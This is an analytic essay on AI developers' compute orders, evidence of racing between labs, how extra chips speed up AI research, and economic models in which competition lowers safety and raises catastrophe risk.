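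*Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI growth and renewable energy, reaches a related result using a model in which two developers choose how capable to make their systems and then set prices. Competition lowers the return on further capability, and a dominant developer has more reason to expand its compute than one that faces a strong rival. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that some older models of research races also predict that companies get discouraged when they fall behind.

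Other models predict that rivals will speed up. A company that is unsure about a large investment usually gains by waiting, because it may learn that the investment is a mistake. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the fear of coming second shrinks this benefit when the winner gets a large advantage. In the paper's model, the danger of a catastrophe does not affect the decision, because a developer that came second would suffer as much from a catastrophe as one that came first. This assumes that the rival will go ahead anyway. If waiting would persuade the rival to wait too, the danger would be a reason to wait. Governments face a similar problem, called the security dilemma, when each arms itself because it fears the other.

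The right prediction depends on how the rewards are divided. In the example with two developers, the second to order can still sell to the remaining customers, so it settles for a smaller business. If almost all the rewards go to the first company to reach some level of capability, a smaller effort may earn nothing, and the rival has to choose between keeping up and quitting.

AI chip orders are also a weak deterrent in some respects. A developer can discourage rivals only with capacity that it can't easily get rid of, so a twenty-year lease deters them more than a rental that either side can end on ninety days' notice. A developer with more chips than it needs can also rent the spare ones to a competitor, as SpaceX did with Anthropic, which strengthens a company that the chips might have deterred.

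There is little sign so far that large orders have deterred the leading developers. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI had signed infrastructure deals worth more than $1 trillion by December 2025. Within a year, Anthropic had made commitments of about $900.9 billion. Smaller companies may have given up, but they would be hard to count because companies rarely announce the orders they decided against.

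### Signals and the fear of ordering too little

Outsiders who cannot yet see how good a developer's next model will be may judge the developer by how much it is willing to spend. Investors may take a large order as a sign that the company expects to grow. Researchers want to work where they will have plenty of chips, and business customers want a supplier that will not run short. After one company announces a huge order, a competitor that announces nothing may look weaker to all three groups.

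This kind of signal is convincing only if a weak company could not afford to send it. A binding promise to pay $100 billion meets that condition, but an agreement for "up to" 5 gigawatts may not. Competition over announcements therefore tends to inflate the headline figures more than the number of chips. Rivals can still react to those figures, possibly by placing firm orders.

In *The gunslinger's dilemma*, Buntz (2026) argues that executives also have personal reasons to spend heavily. If an executive overspends and demand disappoints, the company writes off some of its investment, but the executive can say that everyone in the industry did the same. An executive who holds back and turns out to be wrong loses capacity, staff and customers, and cannot use that excuse.

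If an executive expects, for example, to suffer five times as much from ordering too little as from ordering too much, a large order looks safer whenever the chance of strong demand is above one in six. The executive may therefore order heavily even while thinking that strong demand is unlikely. Rivals' spending strengthens this incentive, because it gives the executive an excuse if the order proves too large and makes falling behind more damaging. Buntz presents this as an argument, without data on executives' careers, so the strength of the incentive is unknown.

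He also describes the choice as a simple game. A company that invests heavily keeps pace with its rivals if they do the same and gets ahead if they hold back. A company that holds back falls behind if its rivals invest heavily. If its rivals also hold back, the industry's spending stays in line with proven demand.

In the game, one company's order leads a second company to order more only if the second would have held back as long as the others did. A company that would rather be ahead than share in that restraint will spend heavily whatever its rivals do. Buntz thinks mutual restraint would take trust and coordination, which suggests that at least some companies would prefer it if they could rely on the rest.

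The fear of ordering too little should also be weaker at young companies than at rich ones. Amazon planned to invest about $200 billion in 2026, up from about $131 billion the year before, according to Buntz. Overspending on that scale would hurt Amazon, but its other businesses could cover the loss. Anthropic could go bankrupt if demand fell short. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

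### A race, or the same customers?

All of this assumes that companies react to each other. But if businesses everywhere want more AI, developers will all order more chips at about the same time even if they ignore each other, just as umbrella shops all restock when it rains.

Orders can also grow much faster than sales without any rivalry. Lee and colleagues show this with a single shop that forecasts demand from its latest sales. In their model, the shop's best order is:

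order = latest sales + m × (latest sales − previous sales)

m = ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(v+1)

Here ρ is the share of any change in demand that carries over to the next period, and v is the number of periods between order and delivery. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and sales rise from 100 to 110. The shop orders 118 if delivery is immediate, about 134 if it takes three periods, and about 143 if it takes seven. The order grows with the wait because it has to cover more future growth.

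These numbers do not apply directly to AI, because a data center lasts for years and is not stock that customers use up. But the largest sites take about seven quarters to build, and developers waiting that long for capacity have the same reason to order ahead of their sales. So if orders grow faster than sales, that does not prove developers are racing.

Better evidence would come from events that affect only one company. If a developer lost customers because of a failed model or a long outage, those customers would move to its competitors. Competitors that order chips to meet demand would then order more, while those mainly trying to keep up with the troubled developer could order fewer. Idle chips would also be informative, since a company that only wants to serve its customers has little use for capacity far beyond what they need.

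The dates of announcements are weak evidence of which company is following which. By mid-February 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had all published much larger investment plans for the year. But large companies publish such plans with their annual results, so the plans would appear within a few weeks of each other anyway.

Anthropic's case is the best documented. On 2 April 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand and that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. During April and May the company announced large agreements with Google and Broadcom, Amazon and SpaceX. It must have been negotiating some of them earlier, but the sequence is what one would expect from a company short of capacity. The SpaceX deal fits this explanation especially well because it provided chips that were already running.

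Anthropic's sales also grew faster than it had expected. Kahn reported in 2025 that the company had told investors its revenue could be as high as $26 billion in 2026. It took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of that year. A company that beats its most optimistic forecast by that much will need more chips than it planned for, whatever its rivals do.

Customer demand explains less about how Anthropic uses the chips. According to Kahn's report on the prospectus, revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times as high as a year earlier, while the cost of serving customers was only about 2.4 times as high. Most of the compute spending went to research, so Anthropic could have served its existing customers with far fewer chips.

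Anthropic might reply that it has to keep improving its models to retain those customers. That is probably true, but it makes a race hard to distinguish from ordinary demand. Axios notes that a developer that buys too little capacity will lose customers to competitors. The number of chips a company needs to satisfy its customers therefore depends partly on what other companies can offer them.

The prospectus also gives more direct evidence of a race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as a plan to have AI models take over the work of improving AI, and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. By his reading, the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. Companies list many possible threats in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one may exaggerate the danger of falling behind. Even so, Anthropic is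 telling investors that its plans depend on what its rivals do.

In Kahn's 2025 profile, Amodei sounded much less worried about keeping up. He called the industry's infrastructure announcements "kind of frothy" and said that businesses should care about bringing in cash, "not setting cash on fire". He joked about his rivals, saying that "some people are trying" to buy so many data centers that their debts become dangerous. His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, described the company as a minor player in compute that used its chips more efficiently than others.

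Anthropic's commitments a year later look like a change of course from those remarks, and a critic could say that it joined the race it had been mocking. But its revenue had grown from a pace of almost $10 billion a year at the end of 2025 to about $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic had just been copying OpenAI, it would probably have placed its largest orders in 2025, when OpenAI was announcing its own. It did order more than a gigawatt of Google's chips that October, but most of its commitments came after its own sales had surged.

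Anthropic has also shown some caution in its recent contracts. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, it secures buildings early and delays buying chips until it knows better what it needs. Hong quotes the prospectus's explanation that buildings take longer to obtain but make up a smaller part of the total cost. A company determined to have more chips than its rivals at any price would order both at once. Anthropic still adds to the competition for sites and electricity, which it reserves before it is sure of using them.

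Growing sales and scarce supply therefore explain the timing of Anthropic's orders fairly well, while competition better explains why so much of the compute goes into research. If so, one company's decision to order less would have a smaller effect than people who fear a chip race might hope. Customers it could not serve would go to its competitors, which would then need more chips. As long as suppliers can sell everything they make, the chips it gave up would go to the next buyer.

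## How far more chips speed up AI progress

A developer can use new chips to train a larger model, test more ideas for improving its models, or run AI agents that do research.

### From chips to capability

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as programming and science problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. A larger pretraining run generally produces better predictions. Researchers measure prediction quality by loss, a number that falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (Kaplan, 2026). His *Measuring model capabilities for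 pacing the frontier* also includes Anthropic's own loss curve. Increasing the size of the run alone has shrinking returns, because each further drop in loss takes more additional compute than the last.

Better methods can stand in for chips. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the compute, it is worth as much as doubling the size of the training run. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, combines the two in a simple product:

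effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

A developer that doubles its training compute and makes its methods three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. But finding better methods also takes chips, because researchers have to test their ideas. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research and development compute for research and experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

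AI agents now do some of this research, and they run on the same chips. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12 percent of its R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). IFP, a Washington think tank, describes a project in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers each spent five to seven days on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent and the humans by 23 percent. A developer with more chips can therefore run more AI researchers and give them more computing power to work with.

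### How developers divide their chips

OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. R&D still got far more compute than the year before because OpenAI's total capacity grew so fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

Anthropic spends a larger share of its compute budget on R&D. By Epoch AI's reading of press reports, it spent $4.1 billion on compute for R&D in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, so R&D made up 60 percent of the total. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. The $9.7 billion that Kahn gave for research computing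 and infrastructure over the same six months exceeds that total, so it probably includes other costs.

These R&D figures include safety work, which used about 6 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute in the July week. If R&D used 70 percent of Anthropic's compute, safety work used about 4 percent of the total, close to the 5 percent in Gan's scenario.

Chips ordered to serve customers can end up being used for research, because most accelerators can do both. But a large training run needs many chips with fast connections between them, which chips spread across several sites to serve customers may not have. Small experiments and AI agents are less demanding, so a developer can run them on almost any spare capacity.

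Contracts can also lead companies to shift chips to research. If Anthropic's customers bought less than it expected, it would already be paying for the idle chips through its minimum payments to cloud companies, and research would be an obvious use for them. Weak sales could therefore free more chips for research, at least until the company ran short of money.

During a shortage, the first chips to arrive may help research less than later ones. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, has said that the company always reserves a minimum amount of compute for developing models, even though this can leave too little for customers, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. If so, new chips will probably go first to customers who have been hitting usage limits, and research will benefit more once those customers have enough.

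### Diminishing returns

Gan models the pace of progress at any moment with one equation:

pace = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

Here F is the capability of the developer's current models, and φ(F) is how productive research is with their help. K is the developer's total compute and x is the share used for research, so x × K is its research compute. The exponent ε, the elasticity, sets how strongly the pace responds to research compute. If ε is 1, doubling research compute doubles the pace. Gan sets ε at one half, so the pace rises with the square root of research compute.

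In Gan's scenario, AI models go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent would stretch this to 22.1 months. The same formula shows what happens if a developer has twice as many chips from the start and changes nothing else:

| Elasticity | Pace with 2× research compute | Pace with 4× research compute | Months needed with 2× the chips (18 without) |
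|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.19× | 1.41× | 15.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.41× | 2× | 14.4 |
| 0.75 | 1.68× | 2.83× | 13.5 |
| 1 | 2× | 4× | 13.0 |

Even at an elasticity of 1, doubling the chips saves only five months. Compute already doubles every six months in the scenario, so starting with twice as many chips puts a developer at most six months ahead. An order that makes compute grow faster year after year would matter more than a single large delivery.

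The value of one half is an assumption. Cotra uses a similar one, treating researchers' labor and compute for experiments as about equally important. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses this version, quoted by Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Three people choosing similar numbers does not make the numbers right, since none of them measured the elasticity directly.

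Developers' budgets offer some indirect evidence about compute's exponent. Under a formula like Greenblatt's, a company that spends its money well divides its research budget between labor and compute in proportion to their exponents. If compute's exponent is 0.45, 45 percent of the budget should go to compute. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, of which $2.9 billion went to everything other than R&D compute and serving customers, including all its staff. Even if all of that $2.9 billion had paid for researchers, compute would have made up 59 percent of the research budget. That suggests an exponent closer to 0.6 than to 0.45, provided that the formula is right, doubling both inputs doubles progress, and Anthropic was not buying more compute than it could use well.

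Past discoveries suggest a weaker dependence on chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute it took to develop each of 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He concluded that limits on compute alone would be unlikely to slow such discoveries dramatically. But among the improvements that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled each year, so future improvements may depend more on chips than past ones did.

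AI agents could also raise the elasticity. When humans do all the research, new chips increase only the compute term in Greenblatt's formula. If agents did all the research and a developer could double the agents' labor by doubling its chips, both terms would double and, because their exponents add up to 1, so would progress. In practice, twice as many agents will not do twice as much useful work. Cotra similarly notes that a team of ten people rarely gets ten times as much done as one person.

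Progress also uses up the easiest ideas. Cotra expects each improvement in methods to take more work than the last, so a developer needs more and more labor or compute to keep the same pace. A delivery of chips could then produce a burst of discoveries that fades unless more chips follow.

### Signs of faster progress in 2026

Some measures of AI progress rose much faster in 2026 than before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

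METR's main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

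Outsiders cannot check the rest. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks Anthropic's unreleased internal models rule out the possibility that it made a single jump with its Mythos model and then returned to its old pace, though one could argue for this from public models alone. As of August, Epoch AI's independent tests had shown no recent speed-up, IFP reports.

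In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation, that Anthropic may have been later than OpenAI to get the full benefit of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The best scores on the Epoch index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, and Epoch AI links this speed-up, which came mainly from OpenAI, to reasoning models. Anthropic had a speed-up of similar size in late 2025. If the explanation is right, Anthropic's pace doubled once, and there is no particular reason to expect it to double again.

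Reasoning training cannot explain the faster progress at OpenAI, because OpenAI's figures cover only pretraining. In November 2026 its chief scientist published loss measurements for thirteen models, going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). They show how well each model predicted the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which none had seen in training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity (roughly, the number of options a model is choosing between at each step) went from falling 2 percent a year to falling 14 percent.

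*gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous commenter, gives a less dramatic account of the sudden improvement. It suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to make its pretraining runs much larger, then solved the problem in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research and began using chips it already had. Gw does not claim this is definitely true, but the timing fits. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025, so it had room for much larger pretraining runs. On this account, much of the improvement came from chips that OpenAI had ordered years earlier, and the pace should slow once it has caught up.

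Lower loss has also not yet produced an equally sharp rise in overall capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says METR hypothesised on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use long outputs, so a model that predicts text very well might still gain less than others from reasoning at length. Whatever the reason, a sevenfold faster fall in loss does not mean that OpenAI's models are becoming useful seven times as fast.

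### Chips or better methods?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI doing more of the research, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. This fits Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, the model that brought its largest jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic interviewed the people involved and credited human research. The paper adds that a larger training run probably helped.

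Tadepalli objects that METR ruled out only training compute. Developers also use chips for experiments, and a company whose researchers have more ideas to test has a strong reason to give them more chips. If AI makes researchers twice as productive and the company doubles their compute to match, labor accounts for 55 percent of the gain and compute for 45 percent in Greenblatt's formula. Splitting METR's 80 percent in the same ratio gives 44 percent for AI and 36 percent for compute, with 20 percent left for other causes.

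Anthropic's staff gave METR some support for this view. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one researcher as being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", no longer on code. However, the calculation assumes Anthropic could keep adding research compute without paying more for each extra unit. If the cost rose steeply, the company would have added less compute, and AI would deserve more of the credit. Tadepalli calculates that the cost would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute to bring AI's share back to 80 percent.

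How far more chips speed up progress affects how much AI must be helping. Cotra calculates that to double overall progress, Anthropic would need to improve its methods about two to three times as fast. If compute for experiments stayed on its old trend, researchers would need to be four to nine times as productive, since labor is only half of the input. She thinks the current figure may be nearer ten, because ideas are getting harder to find, and Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve. But if research compute rose above its trend by the same factor as productivity, a two- to threefold gain would initially be enough.

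*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company's total compute spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023. If its spending on R&D compute had followed that trend from the 2025 level of $4.1 billion, it would have reached a yearly pace of about $11.6 billion in the first half of 2026. The actual pace was about $12 billion to $13 billion, so by this rough comparison, the increase was large but close to what the earlier trend would have produced.

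This counts against Tadepalli's explanation, which is right only if research compute rose well above its trend. The test is imprecise because the 2025 figure comes from press reports, prices change, and Anthropic may have shifted more chips to research after June. Still, METR's view that most of the speedup came from better methods and AI assistance looks more likely for the first half of the year.

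The pace of progress that people now treat as normal still depends heavily on steady growth in chips. If Anthropic's compute had stopped growing in 2025, its methods would have had to improve much faster just to prevent a slowdown. The AI assistance that METR credits also needs chips, both to run the agents and to test their ideas. According to Barlark, METR expected no serious shortage of compute for experiments over the next twelve months. Tadepalli attributes this to Anthropic's ability to keep adding chips. If that is right, the forecast depends partly on Anthropic's orders arriving.

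For a few more years, the largest developers can get more chips by outbidding other users, without waiting for the world's supply to grow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the AI compute in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. After those few years, the largest developers' research compute can grow only as fast as factories make chips, unless they shift more compute from serving customers to research.

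## Models in which racing lowers safety

Competition could make AI development more dangerous in two ways. A developer may cut its safety work to move faster, or it may keep its safety budget but move so fast that researchers have too little time to learn how to control each new AI system. Economists and philosophers have modelled both. Nobody has measured most of the quantities in these models, so their percentages are only illustrations. The models are still useful for showing what has to be true before rivalry becomes dangerous.

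### Cutting safety to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which covers everything that helps it work quickly, so chips would count towards it. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down:

score = c − s

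The team with the highest score builds its AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. At an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company that cares only about its own profits and would go bankrupt if it lost has an enmity of 1, even if it doesn't hate its rivals.

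Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.5, each team knows the other's capability, and enmity is 1. If A took full precautions, its score would be −0.2, and B could win with any safety level below 0.7. B would much prefer winning that way to losing, so A has to cut its safety until B no longer gains by undercutting it.

To win, B has to be less safe than A by more than the gap in capability, which is 0.3. B's payoff from winning is therefore at most A's safety level minus the gap, and its payoff from letting A win is (1 − e) times A's safety level. A can stop cutting when:

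A's safety − gap ≤ (1 − e) × A's safety

This simplifies to:

A's safety ≤ gap ÷ e

So A chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. A would also have won if both teams had taken full precautions, so the competition raised the risk without changing the winner.

If B buys enough chips to raise its capability to 0.7, the gap shrinks to 0.1, A cuts its safety to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent. If A placed a matching order and both teams gained the same amount, the gap and the risk would not change. In this model, a chip order of any size raises the risk if it narrows the gap between the teams.

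Lower enmity makes the race safer. In the original example, A could choose a safety level of 0.6 if enmity were 0.5, and could take full precautions if it were 0.3 or below. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows how companies might lower enmity by promising to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner gave half its prize to causes that both teams valued as much as their own profits, an enmity of 1 would fall to 0.5. If they valued the causes only 60 percent as much, it would fall to about 0.63, and the chance of disaster in the example would be 52 percent instead of 70 percent.

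Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the two best teams are then likely to be closer together. The formula that Armstrong and colleagues derive gives these average chances of disaster when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1:

| Teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% |

These risks depend heavily on how much speed a team gains by skipping precautions. In the table, going from full safety to none adds as much speed as going from the lowest capability to the highest. If capability ranged from 0 to 3 instead, skipping precautions would have less effect on who wins, and the risk with two teams and an enmity of 1 would fall from 67 to 30 percent. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports a similar pattern in a related model, where races are generally at least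 as dangerous when a small lead does more to decide the winner. Learning a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk in that model.

### When a racing lab would accept a delay

In Gan's model, speed makes AI development more dangerous even though each lab always puts 5 percent of its compute into safety research. The model covers a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. The faster a lab gets through this period, the less its safety researchers will have learned by the time its models are most dangerous.

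Each lab chooses a research share and sticks to it. Gan asks when a lab would accept one more month of delay, which depends on four numbers:

| Symbol | Meaning | Gan's value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of competing labs | 3 |
| r | Fraction of its value that a payoff loses when it arrives a month later | 0.25% a month |
| κ | How strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning | 0.075 per month |
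| π | Part of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize | 0.5 |

Let V be the benefit of every lab taking a month longer, measured as the fall in cumulative hazard (the monthly hazard added up over the takeoff period). If only one of the N labs delays, the hazard falls by V/N, because the other labs' models are as dangerous as before. The delay also protects the other labs, but the delaying lab has no commercial reason to care about that.

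Delay has two costs. The lab receives its payoff a month later, which costs it r. It is also less likely to win the prize. With a κ of 0.075, a month's head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 8 percent, and a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5. Three evenly matched labs each have a one-in-three chance of winning, and a lab that falls a month behind loses about 1.7 percentage points of it. That is 5 percent of its chance. Since the prize makes up half of what the lab expects to be worth, it loses 2.5 percent of its expected value. In general this loss is κ(N−1)π/N, so the lab accepts the delay only if:

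V/N ≥ r + κ(N−1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's condition:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

With Gan's numbers, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent a month.

Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together. Their odds of winning don't change, and the hazard falls by the full V, so the labs are better off whenever V is at least r, or 0.25 percent a month. Racing labs need a benefit 33 times as large before they will delay. If a month's delay by all three labs would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 73.5 percent, all three would gain from a rule requiring it, though none would delay alone.

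### How fast the labs go

Gan calculates how much compute the labs would put into research under different arrangements, and what would follow:

| Arrangement | Research share | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
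| Common rule that can add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The extra time makes a large difference because safety knowledge keeps accumulating. After 18 months, safety research has cut the hazard of a given model to about 21 percent of what it would otherwise have been, and after 69 months to about 0.3 percent.

Each lab's compute keeps growing, so by the end of 69 months a research share of just 0.06 percent would be more compute than the lab had in total at the start. The last row of the table describes a more realistic rule, but even with the one extra year it provides, the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent.

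The starting figure of 75 percent is very high. It comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. The bottom is 25 percent, the probability that another group, Samotsvety, gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent.

With the full-speed risk set at 25 percent, racing labs still run that full risk, while a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. The research share under the rule rises to 0.72 percent, which makes the takeoff period about 48 months by Gan's formula. Racing labs now accept a delay only if it cuts hazard by at least 1.7 percent a month, 6.9 times what the common rule requires. The gap in risk between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 to 21 percentage points, which is still large.

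Gan also asks how much of the danger comes from the prize and how much from labs ignoring the harm to others. If speed did not affect who won the prize, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If labs still competed for the prize but each counted all the hazard its own research adds, the risk would fall to 33 percent. These reductions add up to more than the whole gap because the two causes multiply. A lab that ignores two thirds of the harm it causes accepts three times as much hazard for the same chance at the prize. When the full-speed risk is 25 percent, ignoring the harm to others explains slightly more of the gap, on average, than the prize does.

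Racing limits the benefit of larger safety budgets. If every lab had to put 25 percent of its compute into safety, racing labs would raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, using all the remaining compute. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if labs with the same safety budget followed a common rule.

In Gan's model, labs would slow to the same pace as under the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would make the frontier they all shared more dangerous. Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign competitors can read them too.

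### Danger as a reason to slow down

In Gan's model, labs choose their research shares once and cannot respond to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two companies that can observe each other and change speed at any time. Each company's capability raises its own profits and lowers its rival's. A disaster would end both companies' profits, and can happen only while the leading company's capability is above a slowly rising safety threshold.

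As an illustration, suppose that a year of full-speed development raises a company's own profits by 40 percent and lowers its rival's by 30 percent. Suppose also that the safety threshold rises half as fast as a company can develop, and that the hazard is constant whenever the leader is above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give two dividing lines:

- (1 − ½) × (40% − 30%) = 5% a year
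- (1 − ½) × 40% = 20% a year

The lower line, 5 percent a year, is the extra profit growth the companies gain if both race instead of keeping to the safety threshold. If the hazard is below this line, both would rather race, even if they trusted each other completely. The upper line, 20 percent, is the growth a company gives up by slowing down while its rival races. If the hazard is above this line, slowing down briefly is worthwhile even against a rival that never does, so all-out racing by both cannot last. Between the two lines, the companies may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.

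In that middle range, a huge chip order could do harm before any chips arrive if it convinced a rival that the buyer meant to race. Some executives describe their position in similar terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it and replied, "I think so."

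Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress. If the hazard in the example is 6 percent a year and the companies discount future profits at 15 percent, restraint fails once a company can keep new capabilities secret for more than about eight months. At a hazard of 10 percent, that threshold rises to more than three years, because racing is riskier for the company that starts it.

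*Racing to Ruin* uses a harsher setup, in which neither of the two companies can restart once it stops, and the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from using it. Competition then takes them further than a single company would go, but not infinitely far, provided that each sees immediately when the other stops. With one set of the paper's illustrative numbers, a company whose rival never got started would stop after 1.9 units of time, having run a 44 percent risk of disaster. Two competitors might continue to 3.5 units, for a total risk of 78 percent.

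If each company takes long enough to learn that the other has stopped, that limit disappears, and both may race until disaster is certain. The same happens, however quickly they learn of a stop, if each thinks the other is sufficiently likely to be a fanatic that will never stop.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one developer's restraint can change what a rival does next, whereas in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* the rival goes ahead regardless and the danger makes no difference. Which assumption is more realistic depends on whether developers can see each other slowing down and whether they believe the slowdown will last.

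### Copying whatever works

Companies may not calculate as carefully as these models assume. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of 100 developers that copy the strategies of more successful ones. Some always take precautions, some never do, and others start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. Skipping precautions makes a developer faster but may cause a setback that wipes out its earnings.

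Suppose that unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast and have a 60 percent chance of a setback. If the final prize is worth much more than any income along the way, two competing developers earn the following on average per unit of time, as fractions of the prize that a safe developer working alone would earn:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer earns | 0.5 | 0 |
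| Unsafe developer earns | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A developer earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, so unsafe development spreads. But when both developers are unsafe, each earns 0.3, less than the 0.5 each would earn if both were safe.

With the same speed advantage, the two developers would do better if both acted safely when the chance of a setback is above 33 percent. But safe behavior spreads through imitation only when that chance is above 78 percent. Han and colleagues see a case for regulation between those figures. Below 33 percent, they argue that rules enforcing safety would do harm, because taking risks benefits the developers on average.

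That last argument includes only the developers' losses. Han and colleagues say their results still hold if competitors share the damage. But an AI catastrophe would also harm billions of people who had no chance of winning the prize, so a risk that benefits developers on average can still be terrible for everyone else.

The simulations also show that developers that are safe, or that copy their rivals, take over from reckless ones when the prize is many steps away, because income along the way then counts for more. By this logic, a developer that earns a lot from customers and thinks the final prize is distant should be more careful than one that expects to win it within two years.

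### Whether more labs mean more risk

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of mental work.) In the model, when the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

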